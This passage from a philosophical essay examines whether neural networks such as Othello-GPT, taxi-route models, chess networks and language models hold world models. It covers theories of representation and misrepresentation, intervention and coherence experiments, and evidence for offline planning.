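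The argument makes a prediction about behaviour and a claim about content. The prediction now looks wrong, since Millière and Buckner report that leading models now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation. These results don't undermine the claim about content. However good the octopus's answers get, it learned them from patterns in the signals, and one could explain how it learned them without mentioning coconuts. Bender and Koller were asking whether a system understands words, not what its internal states represent, but as Williams points out, the same challenge arises for both.

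One reply is that the signals depend on coconuts, because A and B wrote about the ones they found. Williams doubts that this connection is tight enough for theories based on correlation, since people constantly write about things that are absent, past, possible or made up. A better reply is based on what the octopus is rewarded for. While it only listens, it succeeds by matching B's words. Once it gives advice, A may build the catapult and write back to complain that it collapsed. From then on, facts about rope and coconuts affect which of the octopus's answers succeed, although it still receives only signals. Bender and Koller's story ends before the octopus can learn much from such feedback.

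### A map made of spellings

The octopus is more of a worry because text contains a great deal of usable geography besides statements about where places are. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examined which words lie closest to the names of eastern, western, northern and southern places in static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places were closer to American universities such as UCLA and Purdue. Many single words tracked latitude or longitude with correlations of up to 0.45, though none of them states a coordinate. Country names carried part of the signal, since removing their directions from the vectors reduced a probe's accuracy more than removing the directions for random words did.

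*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a more general account, deriving the shape of learned representations from regularities in how often pairs of words occur near each other. It also predicts how the error of a linear probe for coordinates depends on the number of dimensions the probe can use. The predicted shapes appear in both simple word vectors and deep language models. They persist even when the relevant word counts are changed considerably, because many other words carry the same pattern.

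The map that Gurnee and Tegmark decoded from Llama-2 might be about places, or about which place names tend to occur together in text. These two structures resemble each other, so a network that matches one will match the other to some degree.

### How the theories choose

If activations represent whichever structure they resemble most, we can identify that structure by measuring how closely they fit each candidate. For a language model, this test would probably favour text nearly every time. The activations are computed from text, so someone with enough freedom to choose the statistics can find a pattern in the text that fits them better than geography does. When two structures match each other exactly, as boards and sets of move lists do, the activations fit both equally well, so resemblance can't determine which one they represent.

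On consumer-based theories, a representation is about whatever had to be the case for its consumer to do its job. By this test, the frog's signal is about food and the Othello model's pattern is about disc ownership. The test is less helpful for a pretrained language model, because the later layers' job is to predict words, and they could do that by relying on the facts or on other words.

Williams, following Nicholas Shea, looks for the correspondence that most directly explains success. "Directly" applies to the explanation of the success, not to the chain of causes behind the brain state. The pattern of light on the frog's eye causes the state more directly than the fly does, but it doesn't explain why snapping kept frogs alive.

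### Williams's comparison as a procedure

Williams's idea of varying the fit to each rival structure amounts to this procedure:

1. **Settle the standard.** The network's training decides whether success means predicting what people write or getting the facts right.
2. **Find cases where the structures disagree.** If the real capital were always the city that people mention most with a country, no experiment could separate the two.
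3. **Vary one fit at a time.** At some layer, edit the activations so that they match the real capitals more closely while their match with common word pairings stays the same. Then do the reverse. Loosen each match in the same way.
4. **Compare the effects on success** across a wide range of contexts. The network exploits the structure whose fit makes the larger difference.

The same edit to a model can count as harmful or helpful, depending on the standard used to judge it. Williams imagines that Poland's capital has moved from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of writers still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", the other 10% write "Kraków", and a model gives the two words exactly those probabilities. An edit then lowers "Warsaw" to 40% and raises "Kraków" to 60%. The model's average loss rises from 0.47 to 1.26 bits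 when measured against what people write, but falls from 3.32 to 0.74 bits when measured against the truth. The edit is therefore harmful if the model's task is to predict text, and helpful if its task is to name the capital.

One prompt can't show which structure the model relies on, so the comparison needs many contexts. The next table gives invented losses for two pretrained models that predict text equally well. One uses the real capitals, and the other predicts directly from word pairings.

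| Edit | Loss in bits, model that uses the facts | Loss in bits, model that uses word pairings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Closer to real capitals | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| Closer to common pairings | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| Further from real capitals | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Further from common pairings | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| Random edit of the same size | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Moving the first model closer to the facts makes it better at predicting text, including text by people who are wrong, because its later layers depend on the right capital as a starting point. This pattern of results would favour attributing real-world content to a model that nobody has trained to be truthful. Loosening the irrelevant match does some harm in both columns because, for most countries, the capital is also the most-mentioned city.

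The test would be hard to carry out. A researcher would have to decide what counts as two edits changing two different fits by the same amount. Williams expects the effect to show up at some layer, so searching every layer gives a researcher many opportunities to find it by chance. The researcher would also have to define the rival structure. Simple word pairings are easy to beat, but *Symmetry in language statistics* suggests that the geographical pattern in text is spread over many words, so a fair rival would have to include them.

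Even "what people write" is only roughly the right standard. Ruyant explains in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that developers filter their training data, removing insults, duplicated paragraphs and texts that differ too much from trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia would presumably report Poland's new capital sooner than most people would, so this filtering brings the text standard closer to the truth even before raters are involved.

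### Moving cities about

*More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to actually running this test. It used two fairly small pretrained models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and a list of cities from 100 countries. Distances between countries in the activations matched real distances only loosely, with an average Kendall's τ of about 0.2. Probes could still recover a city's latitude and longitude, and non-linear probes did this better than linear ones, unlike in Gurnee and Tegmark's study.

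In one experiment they trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. They then edited an earlier layer, using the probe to find small changes that would bring the decoded coordinates closer to the true ones. These edits made the classifier more accurate, while moving the coordinates the other way made it less accurate and random noise made no difference. When they moved Tokyo's decoded coordinates towards Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil went up and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea went down, though not by enough to change its answer.

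The classifier was the researchers' own, however, so this shows what one can still read from the last layer after the edit, not what the model does. For that, they gave GPT-Neo prompts saying that a city "is located in the country of" and recorded the next word. They edited the city's vector at layer 12 in 80 small steps:

| Direction of the edit | Accuracy | Average change in the correct country's score |
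|---|---|---|
| Towards the true location | Up by 0.18 percentage points | +0.0118 |
| Away from the true location | Down to nearly zero | −9.25 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses its spatial representations, and suggest that the gain is so small because the model was already close to its best. That may be right, but there is a more mundane explanation for the lopsided result. Steps towards the true location end there, so a vector that starts close to it won't move far. Steps away from it may have no such endpoint, and after 80 of them the vector may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. The random-noise comparison would help to rule this out, but they report it only for the country classifier.

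Williams's complaint about scoring the answers by truth rather than by probability seems less serious here, because people who write which country a city is in are usually right. The lack of a test against a rival explanation, that the vectors reflect word statistics, matters more. Pushing a city's vector away from its true coordinates presumably also pushes it away from the words that usually surround the city's name. A fairer comparison would use places where location and word statistics predict different positions. For example, Caribbean towns lie in the west, but local writers tend to use British spellings, which are a cue for the east. One could move such a town's vector towards its true position, or towards the position that word statistics alone would predict, and see which edit helps more.

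### Bad maps

Suppose someone sketches a village carelessly, and the sketch happens to fit a neighboring village better. If resemblance alone determined the sketch's content, it would be an accurate map of the neighboring village. A sketch that fitted no real village would still be an accurate map of an imaginary one. Inaccurate maps would be impossible, because every mistake would change what the map was about.

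Robert Cummins answered by separating content from target. The structure of a representation fixes its content, which is the arrangement it would fit. Something else fixes its target, which is what the system is supposed to be representing on that occasion. An error is a mismatch between the two. The sketch is wrong because its content doesn't match the village its author set out to draw, even if it would fit another village perfectly.

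The author's intention can fix the target of a sketch. Ruyant, who writes about models that people use to learn about things, thinks intentions are not enough. If a tourist tries to find her way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon, the map intuitively still represents Lisbon, and she is misusing it. If her intention settled the matter, the map would represent Brussels very badly. Ruyant looks instead to norms about the proper use of maps and models.

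A network contains no authors or norms of that kind. On Cummins's approach, the target has to come from the function of the part of the system that produces or calls for the representation. In Othello-GPT, some layers would need the function of supplying the current position to later layers. Whatever pattern they supply would then have the current position as its target, even when its content is some other position. This gives resemblance theorists an account of error, but the account depends on the notion of function used in use-based theories, so it faces the same disputes about whether training can provide functions.

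### Testing for a mistake

Harding also has an experimental test for her third criterion, *Misrepresentation*. Misrepresenting a property is different from carrying no information about it, so a pattern that has nothing to do with nouns and verbs doesn't misrepresent them.

Her example is a model that has to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". Perhaps it takes "waltzes" for a verb. To find out, a researcher needs a **modify** intervention, an edit that moves the answers of every suitable probe towards some chosen answer *q* and leaves other properties roughly as they were. Formally, for each probe *g*, activation *h* and edit *a*,

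*D*(*q* ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*))) < *D*(*q* ‖ *g*(*h*))

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in her control condition. If the chosen answer is the true one, Harding calls the edit a **correct** intervention. Here the truth is "noun". If a probe gave "noun" a probability of 10% before the edit and 80% after it, the divergence falls from 3.32 bits to 0.32. The activation misrepresented the word if and only if the correct intervention improves the output, so the model must now consider the sentence more likely to be grammatical.

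Millière and Buckner describe the same kind of test for grammatical number. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If a probe classifies the subject as plural, and shifting the activation towards "singular" changes the output to "is", that is evidence that a false representation caused the mistake. If the probe already classifies the subject as singular, the error probably arises later in the model's processing.

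They also warn that the procedure, including Harding's version, can identify a misrepresentation only after a theory has supplied a standard of correctness and a candidate content. Ramsey's firing pin example shows why. If someone pulls the trigger but the pin sticks, a probe on the pin would read "not pulled". Pushing the pin into place makes the gun fire, which improves the output by any gunmaker's standard. The stuck pin therefore seems to pass the test for misrepresentation, though it has only malfunctioned.

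Whether a state is wrong also depends on the label the researcher chooses. If the frog's state fires at a bee, there is an error to correct when the label is "fly". There is nothing to edit when the label is "small dark thing", because a bee fits that description. Researchers can't use the experiment to choose between the labels unless something else has settled what the frog is trying to achieve.

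Harding's definition also ties misrepresentation closely to harm to the model's predictions. Suppose Othello-GPT has the wrong colour for a disc in a corner where no possible move depends on it. Correcting the colour would not change the predictions, so by her definition the activation doesn't misrepresent the disc. Most people would say it does, just as a street map can be wrong about a street nobody takes. It may be better to treat her test as good evidence of misrepresentation than as a definition of it.

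### By the system's own lights

The standard of correctness should not come merely from an observer. A false sentence in an encyclopaedia is wrong because of what readers take it to mean, but theories of mental representation are meant to explain how a state could be wrong without a reader. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp* calls this being wrong "by its own lights", and raises the awkward case of a language model that writes that the Earth is flat. If the model's task is to predict the next word, and the text comes from a flat-Earth forum, it has made no error by its own lights.

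This is true of the output, but other standards may apply to the states behind it. A model might predict the forum well by using one state that correctly represents the Earth as round and another that represents what the writer believes. It could also write a true sentence because the errors in two false states cancelled out. Whether a model writes falsehoods is therefore poor evidence about whether its states misrepresent anything.

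The dialogue suggests looking at what training optimised a state to do, as Millikan does. A reader's comment proposes a standard that needs no history. By this standard, whether the observer of the cow was wrong depends on what she expects to see when she shines a torch on it. If she expects a horse's coat, she was mistaken. If she thinks brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, her state may mean exactly "horse or cow at night".

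The idea suits sequence-prediction networks fairly well, because they constantly make predictions that can be checked against the next token. An Othello network whose internal board state has the wrong colour on E6 will sometimes give almost no probability to the move that is played next. But the idea may not avoid the question of function altogether. The output is a list of 60 numbers, and if we call it a prediction that the next move can prove wrong, we already assume that the network's function is to predict.

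### Is an edited board wrong?

Li and colleagues judged the edited Othello-GPT's moves against the altered board, but many of those moves were errors in the actual game. Whether the edited state misrepresents anything depends on whether it is about the altered board or the board in the actual game.

On a theory that uses resemblance alone, the edited state is about the board it fits best, which is the altered one. The state is therefore accurate, and the edit has only changed which board it is about. On Cummins's view, the state's content is the altered board but its target is still the real position, so the state is wrong about one square. His view agrees much better with what the researchers needed to explain the moves.

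Shea's theory also counts the edited state as an error, provided that the match between disc states and discs explains the network's success at predicting moves. The mismatch then explains why the network fails after the edit. Millikan's theory may not give the same answer. The edited state is like a bee dance about a dish that someone has taken away, because the condition that its consumer needs no longer holds, and this suggests that the state is false. But the bee produced her own dance, whereas a researcher wrote the edited state into the network. If content depends on a producer that does its job in the normal way, one could argue that the edited state has no content of its own. The later layers treat it like any other state, which supports calling it false, but I doubt that Millikan's theory requires that answer.

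Under Harding's test, the edited state is a misrepresentation because changing the disc back improves the predictions. But the test is too easy to pass in this case, since undoing any harmful edit will improve the output, whatever the edit did.

Mistakes that the network makes on its own would be much better evidence. The copy trained on tournament games ranks an illegal move first about one time in twenty. A researcher could collect these cases and check whether the probes show a wrong disc on the line that would make the move legal. If they do, and correcting that disc alone removes the illegal move, then the network misrepresented the board and that error caused the move. If the probes show the right discs, the move probably had another cause, such as a habit of good players.

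## Deciding whether the representation amounts to a model

The states in a network might each represent part of a situation without together forming a model of it, just as the signs at a town's junctions don't form a map, however many there are. A tourist could find her way around by following the signs, and each one represents something and can be wrong. But two signs may contradict each other, and she can't use them to plan a route before she leaves her hotel.

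The minimal definition of a world model requires only preserved structure that affects behaviour, so it leaves this possibility open. Millière and Buckner discuss two ways to make it stricter. **Global coherence** requires the representations to satisfy the constraints of the whole domain, so that the system represents what lies beyond a junction in the same way whichever route it took there. **Offline use** requires that the system can run the model without acting on it, for instance to compare what would happen if it turned left or right.

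### Who asks for more, and why

None of the main theories of content requires global coherence for representation. Resemblance comes in degrees, so a map with one misplaced suburb is still a map. Millikan requires only that the consumer of a representation succeeded often enough, in the normal way, for selection to keep the arrangement. The demand for coherence comes mostly from people, such as Yildirim and Paul, who want models to explain reasoning and planning. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) use "world model" in what they consider the prevailing sense in AI, in which a world model tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change.

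Resemblance theorists have more reason to care about offline use, because they think of a representation as a stand-in for its target. But they disagree about how much offline use to require. Gładziejewski's detachability condition requires a representation that works when the target is not acting on it. Ramsey counts a grooved card as a representation, though it steers a car only while the car is moving. Shea's theory requires the system to exploit a correspondence, but doesn't require it to do so offline.

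The two demands are connected. A driver who misremembers a street soon sees her mistake, but someone planning the drive at home does not. If each imagined step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-step plan has about a 90% chance of being entirely right, and a hundred-step plan has only about a 37% chance. A model that is mostly right can therefore guide the next action well but be unreliable for long plans.

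### A city with impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for incoherence in networks that give directions. They used data on taxi rides in Manhattan and a street plan with 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic, and a third on random walks.

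All three networks did very well on the usual tests. Their top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe identified the current intersection from the last layer with 91% to 99% accuracy. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time.

But legal predictions can be very weak evidence. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the game and always gives every column the same probability will make a legal prediction in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are hardly ever full. Two positions can allow the same next move and differ only many moves later, so the researchers tested longer continuations:

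- **Compression.** Take two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. The network passes if it accepts the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction.** Take routes to two different situations, and find the shortest continuations that are legal in one but not in the other. *Recall* is the share of these that the network also tells apart. *Precision* is the share of the differences it draws that are real.

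They also tested how well the networks handled detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with a random legal one. They then ran the same tests on Li and colleagues' two Othello networks. A perfect model would score 1.00 throughout.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes or games, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
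| Taxi, routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Othello, tournament games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The random-walk network told situations apart almost perfectly but failed half the compression tests. It would have passed all of them if the researchers had looked only one turn ahead.

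To find out what city the directions described, they asked each network for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and had a program draw a map to fit the answers, using real streets whenever it could. The random-walk network's map still had streets that supposedly ran north-west but headed east, and others that would need flyovers. The researchers then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just occasional mistakes in reading out a correct map.

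The compression scores probably make the networks look worse than they are. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 continuations that the network accepted after one route. The network failed the test if it gave any turn in those continuations a probability below 1% after the other route. If each continuation had 30 turns and low probabilities occurred independently, a network could fail half its tests even if only one turn in 1,300 fell below the threshold. A low probability may also mean that a turn is unwise rather than impossible, since a network trained only on shortest routes has seen few examples of drivers doubling back. The reconstructed map is better evidence of incoherence, because the network itself generated the impossible turns.

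Training networks to predict several tokens at once can reduce the problem. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), networks trained this way did better on the taxi compression test, though their distinction precision was slightly lower.

### Orbits without gravity

A coherent model should also help with new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving a network a little new information and seeing how it generalised. They call their method an *inductive bias probe*, although it examines the network's answers rather than its activations.

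In the simplest version, the researchers assign each state of the world, such as each Othello position, a label of 0 or 1 at random. They train the network further on a few labelled examples, record its answers for other inputs, and repeat this with new labels. If φ(*x*) is the state that input *x* leads to and *m*(*x*) is the network's answer, they calculate two scores:

*R* = *P*(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′))

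*D* = 1 − *P*(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′))

*R* is high if the network gives the same output for inputs that lead to the same state, and *D* is high if it often gives different outputs for different states. Both measures are needed because a network that always outputs 0 has a perfect *R* but a *D* of zero. Unlike an ordinary probe, this test doesn't depend on whether the researcher labels a disc "black" or "mine", because it only requires knowing whether two states are the same.

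For their main experiment, they trained a network on the coordinates of the sun and planets in simulated solar systems, recorded at regular intervals. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems that weren't in its training data. They then trained it further on a small dataset to predict the force of gravity on a planet. It did this poorly, and the formula that best fit its predictions was nonsense and changed with the sample of data. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the original training data contained up to 20 billion tokens, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the poor force predictions.

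This is good evidence that the network had no Newtonian model, but it may have had another kind of model. Kepler predicted orbits from ellipses without calculating any forces, and a network that only has to predict positions can do the same. On a use-based theory, its states might well represent the shapes of orbits, since getting those right would explain its success. The theory would give no grounds for saying that the states represent forces, which the task never required.

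The Othello results in the same study are harder to interpret. After further training, the networks tended to give similar answers for different boards that had the same legal moves. Yet the edits to Othello-GPT show that a network can use information about individual discs to predict moves, and further training may fail to draw on that information. A poor score on this test therefore shows that a representation isn't readily available for new tasks, but not that the network lacks it.

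### Chess against an adversary

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tried to make chess networks choose illegal moves. They trained 24 networks, some on random games and others on games played by people or chess programs. On ordinary games, the networks with the most training data chose a legal move between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

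The researchers then had each network play black against programs that made only legal moves but tried to provoke illegal replies. The most effective program chose the legal move after which the network would give the highest probability to a single illegal reply. One network, trained to predict the next token on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 97% of its games against this program, compared with 67% against an opponent that moved at random.

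A network trained on 16 million human games was much more reliable when games began with openings from its training data, breaking the rules in fewer than 40% of games against the same program. When each side first made 30 random legal moves, the figure rose to 86%. The network's apparent grasp of the rules seems to have depended on positions being similar to those that people reach. Many of the other networks also became suddenly unreliable once a game was longer than any in their training data, although the rules for moving pieces don't depend on a game's length.

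Balogh and Jelasity conclude that none of the networks is *sound*, meaning that none gives a legal move after every legal sequence. That is a very high standard, which even a club player fails by overlooking a single check. The failure rates are more informative than the verdict, because they show that a determined opponent can reliably find legal sequences after which a network gives an illegal move.

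The study also bears on whether such errors are cases of misrepresentation. The researchers trained probes to read the board from each network's last layer, and used another program to choose the moves that would most confuse the probe. For the network trained on 10 million random games, 86% of the illegal moves it made against this program were also illegal on the board that the probe read. Training a network to report the board as well as predict moves barely changed how often it broke the rules.

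Balogh and Jelasity infer that the decoded board has little influence on the moves. That is reasonable for the last layer, but by then the network may already have used the board to choose its move. The edits to Othello-GPT that changed its predictions started in the middle layers, and similar edits to the chess networks would be a fairer test.

### Coherent behaviour and local rules

These coherence tests are all behavioural, because they compare a network's outputs with the rules of the domain. An internal test would examine how the network produces those outputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg reject behaviour as a criterion for a world model. Their tic-tac-toe lookup table would pass any coherence test without containing a model of the game. They also point out that disputes about world models are usually about how a system works, and often about whether it will still perform well beyond the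 current tests.

The case for behavioural tests is that large networks are hard to interpret, and what researchers find inside one may not predict what it does with new data. In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues add that a probe may decode several descriptions of a situation but can't show which one the network uses.

The experiments suggest that a network can behave coherently without being coherent internally, and the reverse. The synthetic Othello network passes the behavioural tests almost perfectly, but the analysis by Lin and colleagues suggests that it combines many local rules, which Millière and Buckner describe as independent and sometimes conflicting. They also cite the taxi study in support, but the behavioural failures that study found in Othello were in the tournament network, not the synthetic one. In chess, a probe can read a mostly accurate board from a network whose moves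 break the rules. Behaviour should matter most to someone who wants reliable directions, but a claim that a network represents a board needs evidence about its internal workings.

A collection of local rules can still exploit a correspondence. Suppose hundreds of rules each check a few squares and raise or lower the probability of one move. If the rules give better predictions when the states for those squares match the real discs, then the network's success depends on that match, as Shea and Williams require. But the match only has to be good where the rules apply. A network might exploit it in the centre of the board but not at the edges, in which case a claim about its world model should be limited to the centre. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow for this with their *local* world model, which explains a network's behaviour only in some situations. They suspect that local models are the best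 that can be found in general-purpose language models.

Whether the later layers apply one general rule or hundreds of local ones matters little for consumer-based theories, because in either case the layers' success may depend on the same disc being black. These theories do require a mapping rule like the one for the bee dance, and Othello-GPT seems to have one, since its states for individual squares can combine to represent boards it has never encountered.

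The taxi networks are a harder case. Suppose that two routes to Fifth Avenue and 42nd Street leave a network in different states, and that its later layers then accept different turns. The probe decodes the same intersection from both states. But if the later layers' success depends on something in addition to the taxi's location, such as its route, "the taxi is at Fifth and 42nd" may be only part of either state's content, or the wrong content.

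### Reasoning with a stand-in

Swoyer's idea of *surrogative reasoning* explains what offline use would add. A carpenter with planks of three and four metres can add the two numbers and conclude that the planks, laid end to end, will span a gap of six and a half metres. She doesn't have to lift either plank. If *L* gives the length of a plank and ⊕ means laying planks end to end, her method works because

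*L*(*a* ⊕ *b*) = *L*(*a*) + *L*(*b*)

An operation on the numbers mirrors an operation on the planks. Preserving only which plank is longer would not be enough.

For a board game, the corresponding requirement is an internal operation that mirrors making a move. Let *h* be an activation vector, *g* the probe that reads the board from it, and *m* a move. The network would need an operation *T*ₘ on its activations such that

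*g*(*T*ₘ(*h*)) = *m*(*g*(*h*))

Reading the board after the internal operation should give the same result as reading it first and then making the move. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately omit this requirement from their 2025 definition, which covers the state of the world and leaves the effects of actions to future work.

Othello-GPT correctly updates its representation of the discs when a new move arrives in the input. Offline use would require it to work out the effects of a move that nobody has made, and Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that it plays out possible games like this. This should not be surprising for the copy trained on synthetic games, because those games consisted of random legal moves, and looking ahead would not have helped it predict the next one.

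The standard biological example of offline use is the rat's place cells, which John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported in 1971. While a rat is walking, these cells do no more than ordinary indicators could. But they also fire in sequence when the rat is standing still. In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported that these sequences often traced the path a rat was about to take to a remembered source of food.

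Recordings of place-cell sequences that match a rat's next path fit models in which rats plan routes by activating these cells in sequence before they move, as someone might trace a route on a map with a finger. Such planning would be surrogative reasoning, but the recordings alone don't prove that it occurs, because the matching sequence could also result from a decision already made elsewhere in the brain. Showing that changing the sequence changes the path would be stronger evidence.

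### Looking ahead in chess and in language

Some networks seem to look ahead. Millière and Buckner cite a 2024 study in which Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the search program that normally works alongside it. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Altering the activations for the square where that later move would land also impaired the network's choice of its current move to an unusual degree.

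So the network uses information about a future move, which is more than a probe alone could show. But it may not work through the positions in between. An experienced player can recognise a familiar checkmate at a glance and know all its moves without imagining each one. To test whether the network works through these positions, researchers could look for a state that encodes the board after the opponent's reply, alter one piece on that board, and see whether the present move changes accordingly. The study also provides no evidence about whether networks build their own models of a board, because Leela receives the position as input.

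For language models, Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 study by Dong and colleagues, who used a probe to predict features of a whole answer, such as its length, from a model's activations before the model had written the first word. The activations might encode a plan, but the probe could also succeed if they only tracked the type of question, since some questions tend to have long answers.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports better evidence. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already contained states associated with "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the state for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a state for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model evidently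 chose an ending in advance and composed the line to reach it. But it was planning text, so the experiment doesn't show that it can use a model of anything else offline.

Many recent language models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Millière and Buckner explain that this lets them solve multi-step problems that they can't solve in a single pass through their layers. If a model writes down the position after each possible move, compares the positions and then chooses, it seems to be doing surrogative reasoning, with its own text as the stand-in. But it may not rely on the text. In some studies, the validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right, and models trained on nonsensical steps sometimes did better. Researchers can test whether a model relies on its text by changing a written position and checking whether the final move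 changes accordingly. Even a clear success would show only that the language model reasons with its text, not that a pattern in its activations is a model that it can run.

### Whether a static map is enough

One could reply that requiring planning is too strict. A street map on a wall is a model of the town even though it doesn't simulate anything. By the same reasoning, an internal map that guides a network's next action should count as a world model, even if the network never uses it to explore alternatives.

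This seems right as a point about representation. The grooved card helps a car through its course because of its shape, and it would be odd to say that the card represents the course only if the car can also use it to simulate the course when it isn't driving. Requiring more also makes it unclear where to stop. Gupta and Pruthi argue that even a model that can be run may fall short of understanding. They use Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer built from dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. A world model could track every domino and predict that one of them will never fall when the input is 641. The best explanation is that 641 is prime, which is not a fact about any domino.

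The comparison with a wall map is imperfect, though, because people plan with a wall map by tracing routes on it, and a network has no outside user to do this. If its later layers can only use the present state to choose the next move, then the network has what Millière and Buckner call a sophisticated learned *policy*, a way of responding to situations as they arise. It may respond well because it represents the board, but we can't infer that it could work out what the board would look like three moves later.

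It therefore seems reasonable to call the board representation in Othello-GPT a model in the minimal sense, as long as the word isn't taken to imply planning. The case for the taxi networks is weaker, even in that sense. A driver with even a rough map of Manhattan could find another route after an unplanned turn, but the network trained on shortest routes reached its destination only 69% of the time when random legal turns replaced 1% of its own, compared with 99% without detours.
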